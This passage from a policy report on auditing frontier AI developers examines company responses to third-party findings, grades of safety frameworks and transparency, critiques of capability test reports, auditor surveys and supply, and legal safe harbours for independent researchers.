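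Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, that is part of an audit's purpose. But the risk also gives companies a reason to put less in writing, keep the auditor's questions narrow and route sensitive discussions through lawyers. A law could protect honest reports of problems that a company then fixes, but if the protection were too broad, people harmed by the model could lose evidence they needed.

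### Private auditors or government inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on a developer for fees, and the law can give them power to demand evidence. They can also see classified information about attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such inspectors working inside nuclear plants, and the SAFE AI Act would set up something similar for AI.

Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the FAA has long lacked the engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself. An administration may also want an audit to reach a particular conclusion, for example about a foreign competitor's model or a company it dislikes. Private auditors can pay more and may be better protected from political pressure, but in most of these schemes the developer would choose and pay them. Both government and private auditors can be deceived, as when Davis-Besse's owner misled government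 inspectors and Wirecard's managers misled private auditors.

Lawmakers could have private teams do the testing and a public body decide which companies are covered, assign the auditors and repeat some of their checks. New York City let employers choose their auditors and make most of the decisions about coverage, and the city's own checks missed most of what the comptroller's staff found. A second look at only 32 companies was enough to show how weak the enforcement was, and Illinois will probably have fewer developers than that to oversee.

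## Counts of published evidence and surveys of auditors

The reviews of New York City's hiring law largely counted how many employers had posted an audit and how many likely violations the city had missed. Researchers have similarly counted frontier AI companies' public responses to outside findings, and scored the companies on their policies, promises and disclosures. Others have asked auditors what hinders their work. Counts can cover companies that have never given a reviewer access, but they can include only published information.

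### Responses to outside findings

The largest of these counts concerns what companies do with bad news. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which came out in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers then narrowed down the findings:

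| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without an adequate public response | 154 (86%) |

An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard as defined by developers' public safety frameworks. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

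That rule is strict, so the 86 per cent may include problems that companies fixed. A company may repair a flaw without announcing it, sometimes for the good reason that describing the repair would help attackers, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who showed that it was needed. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 in total, or 57 per cent. The public record can't show whether the true figure is closer to 14 per cent or 100. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

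Someone who reads about a serious flaw in a model will still usually be unable to find out whether the company fixed it. The count may also overstate how well companies respond, because a documented safeguard can qualify as a response even if it works badly.

If companies' frameworks are used to define a hazard, evidence that a model treats some groups unfairly would probably not count as adverse, because most frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic risks.

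The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a procedure that would be easy to copy. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to the board's recommendations to the department, and the board publicly tracks what happened to each one.

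### Who runs the published tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers ran 68 per cent themselves. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders paid for much of the outside work. These findings are incomplete because they rely on what evaluators and funders disclose, and Brundage and colleagues note that many system cards mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods.

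The balance is different for harms that safety frameworks tend to leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data labelers. Developers' reporting was sparse, and on bias and environmental impact it was declining. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously.

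Outside testing can't reveal how much data labellers earn or where the training data came from. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a rule. A law requiring disclosure might fill these gaps.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Illinois's auditors will judge developers largely against the companies' own safety frameworks, so vague frameworks would weaken the audits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 such frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

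Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which leaves an auditor nothing to check. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. However, a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems.

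The graders measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn points for a threshold for dangerous abilities that is too high to matter. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a careful company that writes little down would get a low grade.

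The graders' choices also affect the ranking. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Averaging the published scores for the first three areas alone changes the order at the top:

| Company | Overall score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
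| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, falls from third place to fifth. SaferAI, which did the grading, discloses that it had helped write G42's framework. The criteria also come from an earlier paper by one of the graders. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, because it considered much more than the text of their frameworks.

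The median of 18 per cent therefore reflects the demanding standard as much as it reflects the companies. The finding about vague wording is more reliable, since anyone can confirm it by reading the frameworks. The grades don't cover the revised framework that Anthropic released in February 2026.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

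A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9. Only the lower figure is possible, because with 11 zeros and no company meeting all three parts of the commitment, the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.

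The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. The number of questions per commitment also affected the scores. Public reporting had seven of the 30, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws had two.

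Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 answers before discussing the rest. If both had guessed at random, saying yes 53 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, nobody can say for certain whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy".

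### Whether transparency has fallen

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose, from the sources of their training data to how many people use their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies and reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14.

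The large fall may partly reflect changed criteria, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. The researchers added 55 new indicators and adapted the other 36 from old ones. They also made some stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* doesn't mention the change in criteria, but the text does when it reports the lower average.

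Cooperation also fell. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 but only seven in 2025, when the researchers had to search for public information on the other six. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to the draft results, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

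Some of the decline reflects real reductions in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, which no change of criteria explains. It is unclear how much of the 17-point fall comes from such reductions.

Companies usually publish their test results, but often without the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. *Nature*'s referees raised the same problem with DeepSeek.

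The same company can look very different in the three sets of scores:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | In a group averaging 36 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | In a group averaging 36 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | Not graded | 95 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 14 |

IBM is far ahead on transparency but in the middle on the White House commitments, where safety testing and bounties earn points. The first score is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know about training data, and the second to one worried about misuse. Averaging them would not give a meaningful measure of trustworthiness.

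### Whether test reports support their conclusions

Scores like these mostly measure whether a company published something. In 2025 a critic argued that the test results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not justify the companies' conclusions.

The main complaint was that the companies didn't explain how they drew their conclusions from test scores. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but it didn't say which result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for biological and similar risks, with no human scores for comparison.

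The critic also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user would. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 on one set of research tasks for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it.

Some of the replies have merit. Anthropic had said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. One commenter argued that short tests leave out the memory and sustained work that real projects require, so a model can do well on them and still be little use to an attacker. That would make very high thresholds defensible, but the complaint was that the companies had given no reasons for their verdicts, including this one. The critic accepted that Google DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to suggest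 that its model was safe.

The critic's review relied on published reports, so the companies that had published the most also drew the harshest criticism. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not share the results, so the critic could not assess them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare three of the most detailed reports from that spring with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They argue that such reports help build public trust and allow third parties to review a science that is still young.

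### What auditors say obstructs them

The best-known survey of AI auditors, *Who Audits the Auditors?* by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, dates back to 2022. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, received 152 replies to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

The survey found no agreed definition of an AI audit, which made it hard to check a company's claim that it had been audited. The researchers recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings and a role for the people a system might harm. They were more cautious about licensing, saying the field should "potentially" license auditors. The respondents would have gained work from compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence that audits are effective, but their accounts of the obstacles they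 met are more reliable.

Victor Ojewale and colleagues later interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined more than 400 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025). Many of the tools help an auditor evaluate a system or apply a standard. Practitioners had much less help with discovering harms or with getting someone to act on what they found. The Belfer Center's count suggests that the second gap remains.

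Neither study focused on frontier models, and more recent work relies on smaller groups of experts. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 people from AI companies, government and civil society, mainly in workshops between October and December 2025 (RUSI, 2026). The participants identified the risks of each kind of outside access and ways to reduce them. Because they were helping to design a policy, the exercise can't show how common any problem is among auditors.

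*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published audits of how AI components work together in a larger system and concludes that most are closer to evaluations, since they have neither a clearly independent auditor nor a standard to apply. More than half of the documents don't specify who the auditor was supposed to be. More than ten different roles appear across them, and over two-thirds of the audits split the evaluation among several parties. By contrast, outside auditors in aviation must complete training in a recognised quality standard.

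### How short the supply of auditors is

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work in specialist evaluation organisations. Whether that is enough depends on the amount of work. If a year of an expert's time costs $300,000, including overheads, an audit at their moderate level of assurance, which costs at least $1 million, would take a little over three person-years. Auditing each of the six companies that signed the White House accord once a year at that level would occupy about 20 people.

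On those assumptions, there are enough people for a first round of yearly audits. There would be a severe shortage if the companies needed audit teams all year round, as the higher levels of assurance require, or if lawmakers extended the duty to hundreds of businesses that build on these models. Specialists are not interchangeable, and evaluation organisations already have other work. Some of the best-qualified people work for the developers, or worked for them recently enough that they still hold shares.

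### Legal risk to uninvited researchers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation could relieve part of the shortage. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that they are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff and contractors, have fewer conflicts of interest, and can respond quickly to problems. But their work often involves trying to make a model produce forbidden output, and companies' terms of service generally prohibit such attempts. A company could close a researcher's account or, in the worst case, sue under anti-hacking laws.

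Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, it could let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts it has closed.

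Protecting researchers from account suspension may matter more in practice than protecting them from lawsuits, because lawsuits against AI researchers are rare, while losing an account can abruptly end a project. This protection is hard for companies to offer. Attackers can claim to be doing research, so a promise never to suspend researchers would be easy to abuse.

Adoption has been patchy. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety. At the end of 2024, however, eight of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues assessed scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In the 2025 Transparency Index, OpenAI received credit for a public bounty programme that covers its model, while Anthropic did not. The index also has an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators,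 though a disclosed policy doesn't necessarily protect them.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing, promises not to take legal action and exempts researchers from conflicting terms of service. The statement protects researchers only at companies that adopt it, and it doesn't bind prosecutors. In October 2024 American copyright officials refused to exempt research on generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. They reasoned that most of the researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as the platforms' own terms.

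### Where counts and surveys disagree

Auditors surveyed in 2022 wanted clear standards, and in 2026 reviewers of published audits still could not find them. The surveys and the counts of published evidence also indicate that audit findings often lead to no visible action.

The Belfer Center found 449 outside evaluation reports in three and a half years, which doesn't suggest a shortage of outside scrutiny, while Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who get too little access, information and time. Both can be right, because anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the result, but reviewing internal records requires the company's permission. Counting each finding as one item gives an afternoon of prompting the same weight as three months inside a company.

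Companies' own case reports describe flaws fixed within a day and recommendations accepted before release, but the public record shows an adequate response to only 14 per cent of significant findings. Companies choose which successes to publicise, and they probably respond more readily to reviewers they invited, who can raise a problem privately and ask again. A register listing each serious finding, the company's answer and the result of any retest would show how often companies fixed a problem without saying so publicly and how often they left it unfixed.
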